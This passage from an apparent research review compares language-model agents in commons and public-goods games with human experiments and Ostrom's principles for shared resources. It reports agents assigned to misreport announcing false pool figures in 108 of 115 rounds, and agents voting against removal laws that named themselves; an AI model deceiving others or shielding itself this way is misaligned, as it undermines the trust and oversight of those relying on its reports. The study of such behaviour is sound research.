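GPT-4o-mini agents playing kings took 96% of what the peasants left in the pool, which collapsed in the first round. The group earned about 42 in total, whereas each agent had earned about 258 in the equal game, so the kings also ended up worse off. This happened even though the model had answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable amount. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels produced nearly the same result, so those words did not cause the collapse.

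The powerful agent was not always solely responsible for depleting the pool. GPT-4o-mini's agents never took more than their sustainable share in the equal game, but as workers under a boss they exceeded it in 59% of their decisions. Some may have kept taking their usual amount as the pool shrank. Across the eleven models, the pool lasted for less time when the boss or king took a larger share of what the others left (correlation −0.86). This is partly arithmetic, because taking most of the remainder empties the pool.

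Misreporting kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and with five of the six models they understated the pool. Understating the pool can protect it if the peasants take less and the king doesn't take what they leave. With o3, the pool lasted slightly longer on average under a misreporting king than under an ordinary one (8.6 rounds against 7.2), but five runs are too few to show a real difference.

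SovSim takes its roles and payoffs from a 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, but their participants played only once and the pool did not regrow. The experiment therefore gives no human survival rate, and only SovSim's first round can be compared with it. Human kings took an average of 18.16 dollars across 19 groups. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took 17.40, o3's 12.60, Llama's 60 and GPT-4o-mini's 72.60.

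GPT-4o's closeness to people is hard to interpret because the human kings played only once, while GPT-4o's kings had 11 more rounds that their choices could affect. GPT-4o's last round is a better match for the human game. In the run that the paper plots, its king took little until the last round and then took a large share. The paper also reports that human peasants left 13.41 dollars in the pool for the king. But three peasants who can take at most 30 dollars each must leave at least 30 of the 120 dollars, so the 13.41 must be something else, perhaps the average amount each peasant left.

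Cox, Ostrom and Walker also ran a version closer to irrigation, in which the players paid into the shared fund from their own money. Human kings took only $0.63 on average in this version. SovSim leaves it out, so we do not know whether its kings would also take little of the money that others had contributed.

### A test with a canal to maintain

Neither of these agent studies has a maintenance stage, so neither reproduces the irrigation experiment. SovSim also reverses the order of access, because the king takes last, whereas the farmer furthest upstream takes first. The study by Shi and colleagues keeps the irrigation order, but its downstream farmers have no labour to withhold from those upstream.

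A closer test would give agents the same water-supply table as the villagers, ten rounds, fixed positions and the same limited information. It would need to measure how much the agent in each position invests and takes, how the tail-enders' investment changes after a large upstream share, and whether the head-ender then takes less. In some games, a scripted head-ender could take a fixed share whatever the others invested. This would show whether greed itself reduces investment, which remains partly unclear from the human data.

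The same agents should also play a contribution game with equal access. Cardenas, Rodriguez and Johnson (2010) paired such a game with an irrigation game in Colombia and Kenya. An agent that invests little in both games probably isn't reacting to its place on the canal. The CoMSES model *Evolution of Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* could provide a further benchmark. It is meant to explore when simple rule-following players behave like the people in the field experiments.

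Steady contributors may be a problem in the irrigation game. Many small models kept contributing in the public-goods game regardless of the round. At the tail of a canal, such agents would keep the water flowing, but a selfish player at the head would have no reason to leave them any.

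## Ostrom's design principles and rules made by the users

People who share a resource often write the rules for using it. The irrigation villagers voted on how to divide their water, and the most successful groups in Ostrom's laboratory chose their own fines. Ostrom studied field cases and identified eight principles that lasting sets of rules tend to share. Some recent experiments let language-model agents propose and vote on rules, although the researchers had already built several of these principles into the game.

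### Eight principles from long-lived commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed or were struggling. The durable cases included mountain pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, and even the youngest was over 100 years old. The failures included two Turkish fisheries. As Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, recount, Ostrom's group at Indiana University wanted to know which rules worked best, but the successful cases did not share any particular rules. They had more general features in common:

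1. Clear boundaries: people know who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. Rules that fit: limits on when, where and how much people take suit local conditions, and those who get more from the resource also put more work or money into it.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: someone checks the resource and what people take, and is either a user or answerable to the users.
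5. Graduated sanctions: a first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and nearby.
7. The right to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested organisation: in larger systems, small groups run their own part and belong to wider bodies that handle what the parts share.

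The principles matter mainly because they help people trust one another. Conditional cooperators will limit their catch if they expect others to do the same, and monitoring and penalties give them reason to expect it.

### Taking turns at Alanya

One of Ostrom's examples, from fieldwork by Fikret Berkes, was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. By the early 1970s, they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent about a decade trying out ways to share the spots.

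The fishers settled on a system in which they list all the usable spots, spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next. Each September, they draw lots for starting spots. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January and one spot west every day after that, because the fish migrate. With ten boats and ten spots, every boat would fish the best spot every tenth day.

The fishers designed this arrangement themselves, and it suits local conditions. Monitoring it takes almost no extra effort. A fisher who takes the best spot out of turn will meet the person whose turn it is, who has good reason to object. Other fishers support the objection because they want their own turns protected, and they usually settle the matter in the coffeehouse.

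Ostrom nevertheless rated Alanya's institutions as fragile. The fishery had no firm limit on who could join, and the fishers' right to make rules had only weak official recognition. The rules also control where people fish, not how much they catch, so they ended the fighting without necessarily protecting the stock. GovSim's lake has no good or bad spots, so its agents could not have invented this solution.

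### Which principles go with success

Cox and colleagues tested the principles on 77 cases from studies published after Ostrom's book. They split three of the principles in two. For each case, they recorded which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The table gives the share of cases that succeeded.

| Principle | Succeeded when present | Succeeded when absent | Cases with data |
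|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 79% | 8% | 63 |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 71% | 36% | 42 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 80% | 0% | 30 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to inputs | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| 3. Collective choice | 74% | 27% | 49 |
| 4A. Monitors present | 76% | 14% | 63 |
| 4B. Monitors accountable to users | 96% | 20% | 38 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 65% | 25% | 36 |
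| 6. Conflict resolution | 76% | 25% | 42 |
| 7. Right to organise | 68% | 30% | 51 |
| 8. Nested organisation | 68% | 36% | 51 |

Communities succeeded more often when each principle was present, and the association was statistically significant for every principle except nested organisation, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Having monitors helped, but whom they answer to seems to matter even more. Of the 28 communities with accountable monitors, 27 succeeded.

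Two neighbouring forests in Nepal show how accountability can work. In one, the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised them. In the other, at Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, and the users had no say over the guards' work. People there were starting to take too much timber.

The principles do not cover everything that affects a commons. Several studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that access to outside markets could undermine arrangements that had worked in isolation, partly because people came to depend less on the shared resource. Some communities may also manage without formal penalties. In one district of Zimbabwe, for example, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus about water.

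### Combinations of principles

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) report that a single principle reveals little about whether a commons will last. They recoded 69 of the same cases using the 11 components in the table. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 components, and unsuccessful ones had 4.3. They report that every case with ten or eleven succeeded, but their breakdown by resource gives success rates of only 83% to 86% for forests and irrigation systems with "more than 9", probably because that group includes cases with exactly nine.

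Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of principles mattered. The method searches for sets of conditions that appear in successful cases and not in failures. It requires complete data, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. They ran the analysis on those 27, then twice on all 69, first counting every principle with missing data as absent and then counting it as present. They had more confidence in combinations that appeared in all three analyses.

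For every kind of resource, it was important that rules fit local conditions and that users benefited in proportion to what they contributed. The importance of other principles depended on how much the resource moves. Clear user boundaries mattered most for highly mobile resources such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as a forest or the water in a canal system. This makes sense because a tuna stock is hard to monitor, but it is possible to limit who fishes it.

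The evidence is thinnest for fisheries, the setting that most agent experiments use. Of the 20 fishery cases, four had graduated sanctions, four did not, and 12 had no usable information about them. Thirteen had no information about whether monitors were accountable.

### Selection of cases and direction of causation

The field evidence depends on which communities researchers chose to study and what they wrote down. Ostrom's failed cases matter because she could not have learned from surviving commons alone whether the failed ones had the same features. Later reviews cover more cases, but many of the case descriptions leave out some of the principles, and selective reporting can create an apparent association between the principles and success where none exists.

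Suppose monitors make no difference, and half of 20 successful commons and half of 20 failed ones have them. Suppose also that researchers always report whether a commons had monitors when this seems to explain the result (a success with monitors or a failure without), but only half the time otherwise. The published cases would then have a 67% success rate with monitors and 33% without. Researchers would have to omit this information much more often to produce a gap as wide as the one for accountable monitors, but data on that principle exist for only half of the 77 cases.

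Researchers who knew Ostrom's principles may have looked harder for them. Cox and colleagues could partly check this because 31 of the 91 studies they reviewed never mentioned the principles. Those 31 studies supported the principles at least as well as the others did.

Baggio and colleagues reused the earlier cases, so their analysis is not an independent replication. Their definition of success also required an absence of conflict and distrust, whereas Cox and colleagues looked only for good long-term environmental management. Barnett and colleagues (2020) note in *Defining Success in the Commons* that researchers have no agreed definition, and that an outcome that is good for one group of users may be bad for another. A broad definition can also make the principles look more effective than they are. If a community counts as successful partly because its members trust one another, then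 fair rules and ways to settle disputes will be correlated with success almost by definition.

The condition of a resource can also affect the rules its users adopt. One study in the Indian Himalaya found better forests where villagers had hired a guard for more months. Another, of 95 community forests in India, found worse forests where there was a guard, because villagers tended to hire one after their forest had deteriorated. A survey taken at one moment could therefore make it look as if guards damage forests. Trust could make rules look more effective than they are, since people who already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on rules and to limit their use of the resource.

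### A weakly enforced rule from outside

An experiment avoids these problems because the researchers decide who gets which rule. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, asked villagers in rural Colombia to decide how much time to spend collecting firewood from a shared forest. Collecting more earned a villager more but reduced the quality of everyone's water. After some rounds without any rule or discussion, some groups were allowed to talk between rounds. Others had to follow a limit set from outside the group, with a small chance of inspection and a fine for anyone caught exceeding it.

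Standard theory predicts that even weak enforcement helps a little. If an extra hour of collecting earns 5 points, and inspectors catch it one time in 20 and impose a fine of 40 points, the fine reduces the average gain to 3 points. Some people who would have collected for the extra hour to gain 5 points may not do so for 3.

Under the rule, villagers collected less firewood at first but soon went back to collecting more, and they did clearly worse than the groups that could talk. Their choices also became more selfish, which the researchers called crowding-out. Before the rule, many villagers had held back out of concern for their neighbours. Afterwards, they seem to have treated collecting firewood as a gamble on whether an inspector would come.

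The rule was both weak and imposed from outside, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these was the problem. A strictly enforced outside rule might have worked well. Still, the result fits a case from Nepal, where Dhulikhel's municipality banned people from taking anything from the forest, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected. Few people complied, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

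### Agents that write laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a fishery in which agents write their own laws as short computer programs. Five copies of a model share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven tons of fish a round. An agent that runs out of both fish and savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

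After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources among agents and a common treasury, and remove agents from the group. A program tests each proposal on a copy of the game and returns it to the agent that proposed it if it breaks the basic rules. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

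The researchers ran eight models five times each in three versions of the lake. In the first, the lake can supply 50 tons a round and the agents need 35. In the second, the lake shrinks, and the agents can all survive only if they spend the early rounds saving nearly everything they don't need. In the third, it shrinks until it supplies 28 tons a round, which is enough for four agents but not five.

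With plenty of fish, 30 of 40 groups that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 groups that could only talk. The difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and it varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one. When fish were scarce, laws hardly helped. In the second version, two groups succeeded with laws and two without, and in the third, one succeeded with laws and none without.

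The agents were not short of ideas. Across the three versions, they made 2,171 valid proposals and passed about a quarter of them.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help for poorer members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal of members named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal of members if a condition is met later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The agents often proposed removing members but almost never voted for it when the ballot listed names. In most runs, this left too many agents for the shrunken lake to feed. Rejecting these proposals was sometimes reasonable. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone would have removed two or more members, although a full lake could feed four. The only one of the 118 that passed removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. It was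 described as a fair lottery, but the code chose members by how long they had been in the game.

That group was the only one counted as a success in the harshest version under ordinary voting. The researchers counted any run that lasted 12 rounds without starvation, even if members had been voted out. As in the field studies, the result depends heavily on how success is defined, and few people would call a fishing community successful if it had expelled all but one of its fishers.

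To learn why removals failed, the researchers put slightly different versions of one law to a vote. Agents approved it 8% of the time when it removed a named member at once, and 55% when it would remove someone later and the ballot named nobody. Two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal in their explanations, so the higher approval was not simply due to agents overlooking it. Agents also protected themselves in the harshest version, where those who had written a removal law usually supported it when the ballot named others, but mostly opposed it when they were named themselves.

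The researchers then changed the harshest version in three ways, again with 40 runs each. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote produced six successes, so voting was not the only obstacle. Asking the models to reason at length before proposing and voting produced 11 successes, all by removing members. Starting with 100 tons in the treasury also produced 11, but ten of those groups kept all five members. Once the lake had shrunk, a group of five was seven tons short each round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game if the agents passed a law distributing it.

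People did not play this game, so we don't know whether they would remove members more readily. In the gossip experiment described earlier, people voted to exclude free-riders, whereas the agents here had to decide whether to expel someone who might have done nothing wrong. The agents seem to care about that distinction when a prompt raises it. In a separate test, approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the prompt required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the law provided. The researchers supplied these requirements, which are close to the idea behind graduated sanctions.

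### Norms under hidden payoffs

Agents in GovSim know how the lake works and can calculate a good limit, whereas fishers usually have to learn this from experience. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a game closer to the fishers' situation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. The agents choose how much effort to put into fishing without being told how effort affects the catch or how the stock regrows. They see their own results and those of a few others, and can pay to punish another agent. Each round, they also propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them, and every agent sees the winning norm before the next harvest.

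An agent must consume a fixed amount each round, and a run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves. Groups can therefore fail by fishing too little as well as too much. Some groups of smaller models that started with an altruistic instruction starved even though fish were plentiful.

Gupta and colleagues tested the separate effects of voting and of learning from successful peers in three models. The table shows the average number of rounds survived, out of a maximum of 50. The figure for both together is calculated from the other three and the overall average of 21.0, since each version had the same number of runs.

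| What the agents could do | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learn from successful peers | 17.6 |
| Vote on a shared norm | 27.1 |
| Both | 23.0 |

Voting on a norm helped considerably, but learning from peers had little effect and may even have reduced the benefit of voting. In a declining fishery, the most successful fisher today may be the one overfishing, so agents that imitate success can make the collapse worse. Results also differed greatly between models. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups survived for only 16.7 rounds on average, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B survived for 32.3.

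Agreement on a norm was not enough to sustain the stock. Claude Sonnet 4's agents held very similar norms, but in the richer environment their groups usually lasted about 30 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1's often lasted all 50. DeepSeek-R1's agents changed their proposals as they learned more about the stock, whereas GPT-4o's agents kept theirs much the same, so part of DeepSeek-R1's advantage may have come from revising its rules.

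Gupta and colleagues say that the game reproduces known findings about people, including that cooperation declines once punishment is no longer possible. But they checked this with simple programmed agents, so the study doesn't show how people would play the game. It also doesn't show how much punishment helped the language models, because every version in the table allowed it.

### Rules that nobody suggested

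Both of these studies invited the agents to make rules. In *MASTOC-LLM*, Tuoti (2026) asks whether agents develop monitoring, graduated sanctions and ways of revising rules without being invited to. Three agents keep cows on a shared pasture and decide each round whether to add some, remove some or leave the herd as it is. In some versions, they also remember recent rounds and send each other short messages.

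In preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Tuoti found four recurring patterns of collapse. In one, defection spread through the group, and in another, agents overshot and then panicked. When the patterns began depended on the agents' memory, communication and language model. These results are only a first indication, because Tuoti does not say how often the patterns occurred and CoMSES, the library that hosts the simulation, has not reviewed it.

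The game also gives agents few ways to penalise one another. An agent that objects to a neighbour's herd can complain, or it can add cows of its own, which harms everyone. People who share a real pasture could impound an animal or refuse to help its owner. If graduated sanctions fail to appear in the game, the reason may be that agents lack the means to impose them.

### Which principles the agents were given

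The table compares the eight principles with what happened in the two studies that let agents vote.

| Principle | Supplied by the researchers | Done by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | A fixed group and one known resource | Proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it |
| 2. Rules that fit | No maintenance work to share | Set catch limits, and in some models revised norms; sharing costs not tested |
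| 3. Collective choice | Proposals and votes | Used the vote they had; never had to create one |
| 4. Monitoring | Information about others' catches | Did not need to appoint monitors or hold them to account |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Ready-made penalties | Could set penalties or choose whom to punish |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Discussion before votes in one study | Not tested |
| 7. Right to organise | Freedom to make rules within the program's limits | Not tested against an outside authority |
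| 8. Nested organisation | A single group | Not tested |

The agents mostly contributed the content of the rules, while the researchers supplied the means of making and enforcing them. The fishers at Alanya took about ten years to work out their own. The studies also leave out accountable monitors and benefits in proportion to inputs, the two components for which Cox and colleagues found the highest ratio of supporting to contradicting cases. An agent version of the irrigation game could test proportional benefits, because its users have to pay for the canal before they can share the water.

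### Proposing, adopting and obeying

A rule protects a resource only if somebody proposes it, the group adopts it and people follow it. In GovSim-SelfGovern, agents readily proposed removals but did not adopt them. Dhulikhel had a rule that its residents did not follow. In NomicLaw, another simulation with language models, agents propose and vote on rules that the program never carries out, so it provides evidence only about the first two steps.

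GovSim-SelfGovern leaves out the third step because the program enforces every law. This removes the main problem people face after they agree on a limit, so the results are a poor comparison with groups that have to rely on promises. Perfect enforcement also cannot help if the limit is wrong. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws took more than the sustainable harvest in about 20% of rounds, almost the same as groups without laws.

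The agents in Gupta and colleagues' study could follow or ignore the norm they had voted for. Survival times don't show which they did, since a group may collapse because its members broke a good norm or because they followed a bad one. Many norms in ordinary language are also too vague to check against what the agents harvested.

Researchers could measure obedience by comparing three groups of agents. The first would vote to adopt a numerical catch limit, with nothing to enforce it. The second would receive the same limit from an outside authority, with a small chance of inspection and a fine, as in the Colombian villages. The third would have no limit but could talk. If the second group caught more than it had before the rule, it would show the same crowding-out as the villagers. If it kept to the limit however small the fine, a weak rule that fails with people might work with agents.

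## Why agents and people differ

Language-model agents can look greedier than people in one game and more generous in another. GPT-4 agents stripped an orchard that people preserved, yet most small models gave far more than people do by the end of a public-goods game. Neither selfishness nor kindness would produce both results. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, which experiments can partly separate because each implies different behaviour.

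### Weak forecasting of the resource

Piatti and colleagues think most models fail in GovSim because they cannot work out how a greedy catch will later affect the group. If so, models that are better at this reasoning should sustain the resource for longer, and telling a model how a greedy catch will affect the group should help it do the same.

The models were given four tests outside the game, each with 150 problems, to check the first prediction. R² is the share of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line fit to the test score.

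| What the model had to do | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| Answer basic questions about how the resource changes | 0.69 |
| Choose a sustainable harvest on its own | 0.92 |
| Calculate the sustainable limit, assuming that everyone harvests equally | 0.76 |
| Calculate the limit after forming its own view of what others will do | 0.82 |

These relationships are strong, but they are based on at most 15 models. Larger models tend to do better at most things, so many other tests of ability might also have correlated with survival. The highest figure is probably the least informative, because choosing a sustainable harvest alone is almost the same decision as in the game.

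For the second prediction, Piatti and colleagues used universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival time rose by about four months on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units.

However, the amount given in the sentence was the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to forecast anything. The improvement could come from moral reasoning, from being given the number, or from both.

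The reproduction by Curvo and colleagues suggests that much of the sentence's effect came from the catch limit it stated. GPT-4o's agents already kept the lake healthy without the sentence, but with it they caught 116 tons each over the year instead of 71. Learning the limit gives agents a reason to fish more, which thinking about the effect on others does not. GPT-4o-mini's agents emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but with it they caught exactly 120 tons each, the most the lake can sustain. To separate the two effects, researchers could tell some agents only the limit and ask others what would happen if everybody did the same, without giving the limit.

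The trash scenario is the main difficulty for this explanation, because it has the same arithmetic as the fishery and most models did better in it. Llama-2-13B's agents emptied the lake in the first month even when the prompt stated the limit, but they kept the house livable for all 12 months in every run. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, meaning that agents try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Models may also do a lot of whatever job the prompt gives them, which would empty a lake of fish but keep a house livable by clearing its trash.

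We also don't know whether agents forecast worse than people, since no people took the four tests. Students in one irrigation experiment had poor quiz scores, which suggests that people can misunderstand such games too.

Newer models can understand regrowth and still exhaust a resource. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in groups of five copies of the same model. In its orchard game, a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. The agents could not talk, and they had to discover some rules, such as how an apple's colour and ripeness affect the regrowth rate. Each group played the same orchard five times, for up to 400 steps per game, and the agents kept notes between games.

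No group had any apples left at the end of a game. Claude's agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow, and their orchard lasted much longer than the other groups' orchards. But from the third game on, nearly all of them noted that waiting did not benefit them because the other agents would take the apples anyway. They understood how the resource worked but did not expect one another to hold back, which is a problem for people too.

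### Training towards cooperative answers

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people find helpful and considerate. This stage, called post-training, may leave the model with a habit of sharing. If so, agents would give even when giving benefits nobody, and they would give less when a prompt tells them to be selfish.

In the collective-risk game, four of five models contributed money when the risk was zero, but most of these contributions disappeared once the prompt stated a selfish goal. Similarly, in Bin Tareaf's experiments, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in none when the prompt described the agent as self-interested. Cooperation in these models seems to be a default that a few words in the prompt can override.

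That does not explain where the default comes from. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* proposes post-training as the source, but only as a hypothesis. It also suggests that an equal split may be an obvious answer that a model can work out from the target without a hint.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the source of its giving. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of 100 units to give to a stranger who has no say. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 46.4% on average, while people give about 28%. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish", so its default was close to its generous behaviour.

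The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under the two descriptions. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many separate patterns called features. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as splitting equally. The researchers selected the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts, about 0.02% of the total.

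To test whether these features affected giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set selected features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the 328 features most active in multi-step reasoning problems, relative to simpler judgments, reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing another 328 features, chosen at random from the rest of the selected set, reduced it by only 0.6 points.

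Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single adjustment that could make the model more generous or more selfish, and applied it to other games without describing the agent's character. The model contributed more to a public good with the generous adjustment and less with the selfish one. In a game about entrusting money to another player, it invested 16.4% of its endowment with no adjustment, 43.2% with the generous one and 2.8% with the selfish one. Answers to number puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment did not simply make the model choose larger or smaller numbers.

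This is good evidence that the model's giving in different games depends partly on the same internal features. A general tendency to share would explain that better than a separate memorised answer for each game. But the experiment does not show that post-training created the features, because the model may have learned them from ordinary text, which also describes plenty of sharing. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would help settle where they came from.

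The features may also work differently over repeated rounds. Llama-3.1-8B's contributions rose during SILICA's public-goods game, whereas people's contributions decline. Researchers could apply the selfish adjustment in all ten rounds to see whether the model's contributions then decline too.

Differences among models make the training explanation harder to test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which uses 38 games, reports that cooperation varies between providers and between model generations. Differences in training could produce this variation. But if training can account for any level of cooperation, the explanation predicts very little unless we know what a particular developer trained the model to do.

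A habit of dividing things equally might explain why agents empty lakes, which a general habit of kindness also fails to explain. Twenty tons each is an equal division of all the fish in GovSim's lake, 20 units each is an equal share of the target in the collective-risk game, and 46.4% is nearly half the money in the dictator game. An agent that equally divides whatever total appears in its prompt would both overfish and pay for protection it does not need. This habit could explain several results that otherwise seem contradictory, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

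### Memorised experiments

Many papers and textbooks describe the classic experiments, so models were probably trained on these descriptions. A model might repeat the published result instead of responding to the payoffs in its prompt. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs in SILICA so that the published human behaviour was no longer the most profitable.

In SILICA's ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points. People often refuse offers below about a third of the points, although refusing normally leaves both players with nothing. In the altered version, a responder who refuses still gets 40 points. A responder trying to get the most points should therefore refuse any offer below 40, while one who repeats the human pattern would start accepting at about 33.

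Only offers between 30 and 40 points distinguish these two explanations. At first, copies of each model made offers to one another, and seven of the nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each. The table shows how the highest offer each model usually refused changed when refusing began to earn it 40 points.

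| Change in the highest refused offer | Models |
|---|---|
| Refused up to 37, as the payoffs required | R1-Distill |
| Rose | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral-7B (50 to 45) |
| Appeared only in the altered game, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Did not change | Three models |
| No clear cut-off in the altered game | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B |

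Bin Tareaf counted only R1-Distill, the one model in the set with special reasoning training, as following the payoffs. This may slightly understate how well Qwen2.5-7B followed them, because refusing an offer of 40 also pays 40, so a cut-off there does not reduce the payoff.

He considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because it accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned more. However, this model had no cut-off in the ordinary game, where a memorised human boundary should have been easiest to apply. It may instead have adjusted to the new payoffs, but by too little. Memorisation also cannot explain the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, which accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

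The altered prisoner's dilemma gives better evidence of memorised behaviour. Cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, so there was no reason to defect at the end. Three of ten models still defected in some final rounds. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it had learned that players defect in the last round.

Memory of past experiments explains public-goods play less well. It could account for models contributing about half their endowment in the first round, but the later decline in people's contributions is at least as well known, and most of these models did not reproduce it. In SILICA, a model's ability to name an experiment from its instructions also did not predict its behaviour.

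Bin Tareaf describes altered payoffs for the other four games, but not for the public-goods game. A similar test of that game could raise the marginal per-capita return to 1.2, so that players earn more from a token they give than from one they keep. A player who follows the payoffs would then give everything, while one who repeats the published pattern would start by giving half their tokens and give less over time.

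### Copies of one model

Human contributions decline partly because conditional cooperators give less when someone free-rides. If a third of people are free-riders, a random group of four has about a 20% chance of containing no free-riders. A group of agents that all run the same model may well contain none, in which case no agent gives the others a reason to contribute less.

Piatti and colleagues made the copies in GovSim especially similar by always taking the model's most likely output. With some randomness in the output, copies can come to behave differently. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), average cooperation in a ten-round public-goods game started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0. The paper suggests that one agent sometimes free-rides early by chance and the others react. Cooperation often fell more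 steeply when the prompts were in Vietnamese. The prompt language affects how the agents react, but they are still copies of the same model.

Copies of the same model can also develop different roles through experience. Guo and colleagues ran a second game in which agents earned points only by picking apples, but apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river. With nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned in later games. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, total cleaning stayed high, so this may have been a useful division of labour. With GPT-6 Sol and three other models, the groups cleaned less and earned less. One agent noted that it could rely on the others to clean while it harvested. Free-riding and a decline in cooperation can therefore occur among identical models, without any mixture of types.

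Mixing models can change the result considerably. Guo and colleagues also formed groups of five different models, one of which was Claude Opus 5.5. In the river game, Claude's agent kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model group except the all-Claude one, but Claude's agent earned far less than it had in that group.

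In the orchard, Claude's agent stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the trees were bare as early as in the groups without Claude. One agent can clean a river for everyone, but it cannot stop four others from picking apples. Testing a group of Claude copies would therefore overstate how well Claude can protect an orchard among other models. These results cover only three randomly generated versions of each game.

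Mixing models sometimes helps. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which a group must keep paying for some time before it receives any return. Mixed groups were more likely to get through this stage than uniform groups. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna's agent gave only 10.5 units, about half its usual amount, when its five partners ran on Grok. A conditional cooperator would normally give more to a generous group, but this group would reach its target without the extra money.

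None of these mixed groups played the ordinary public-goods game in which human contributions decline. A direct test would be to mix the models from SILICA in groups of four and see whether the steady givers begin to give less. The result would depend on which models were mixed, because three models that give 50% regardless of the others would not react to a free-rider.

### Reasoning about the payoffs

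If longer reasoning mainly helps an agent find the move that pays best, its effect on cooperation should depend on the game.

| Game | What careful self-interest favours | What happened with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GovSim's fishery | Leaving fish for later months | Reasoning models generally did better |
| Shared energy reserve under the harshest conditions | Drawing slightly less | One of three models improved |
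| Public goods with optional sanctions | Giving little where nobody can punish | Some reasoning models often free-rode |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end | Defecting | Qwen3-8B almost stopped cooperating |
| Altered ultimatum game | Refusing offers below 40 | Only the reasoning-trained model clearly did so |

The evidence is clearest for the prisoner's dilemma and the energy reserve, where researchers varied reasoning within the same model. Most other results compare different models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

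*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* has this problem too. Its groups of Llama-3-8B got past the stage without returns, but its groups of Qwen2.5-7B tended to free-ride and never did. The paper describes Qwen as the stronger reasoner and Llama as more intuitive. But Qwen2.5-7B also gave less than Llama-3.1-8B in SILICA, so the difference may lie in the models' general tendency to give.

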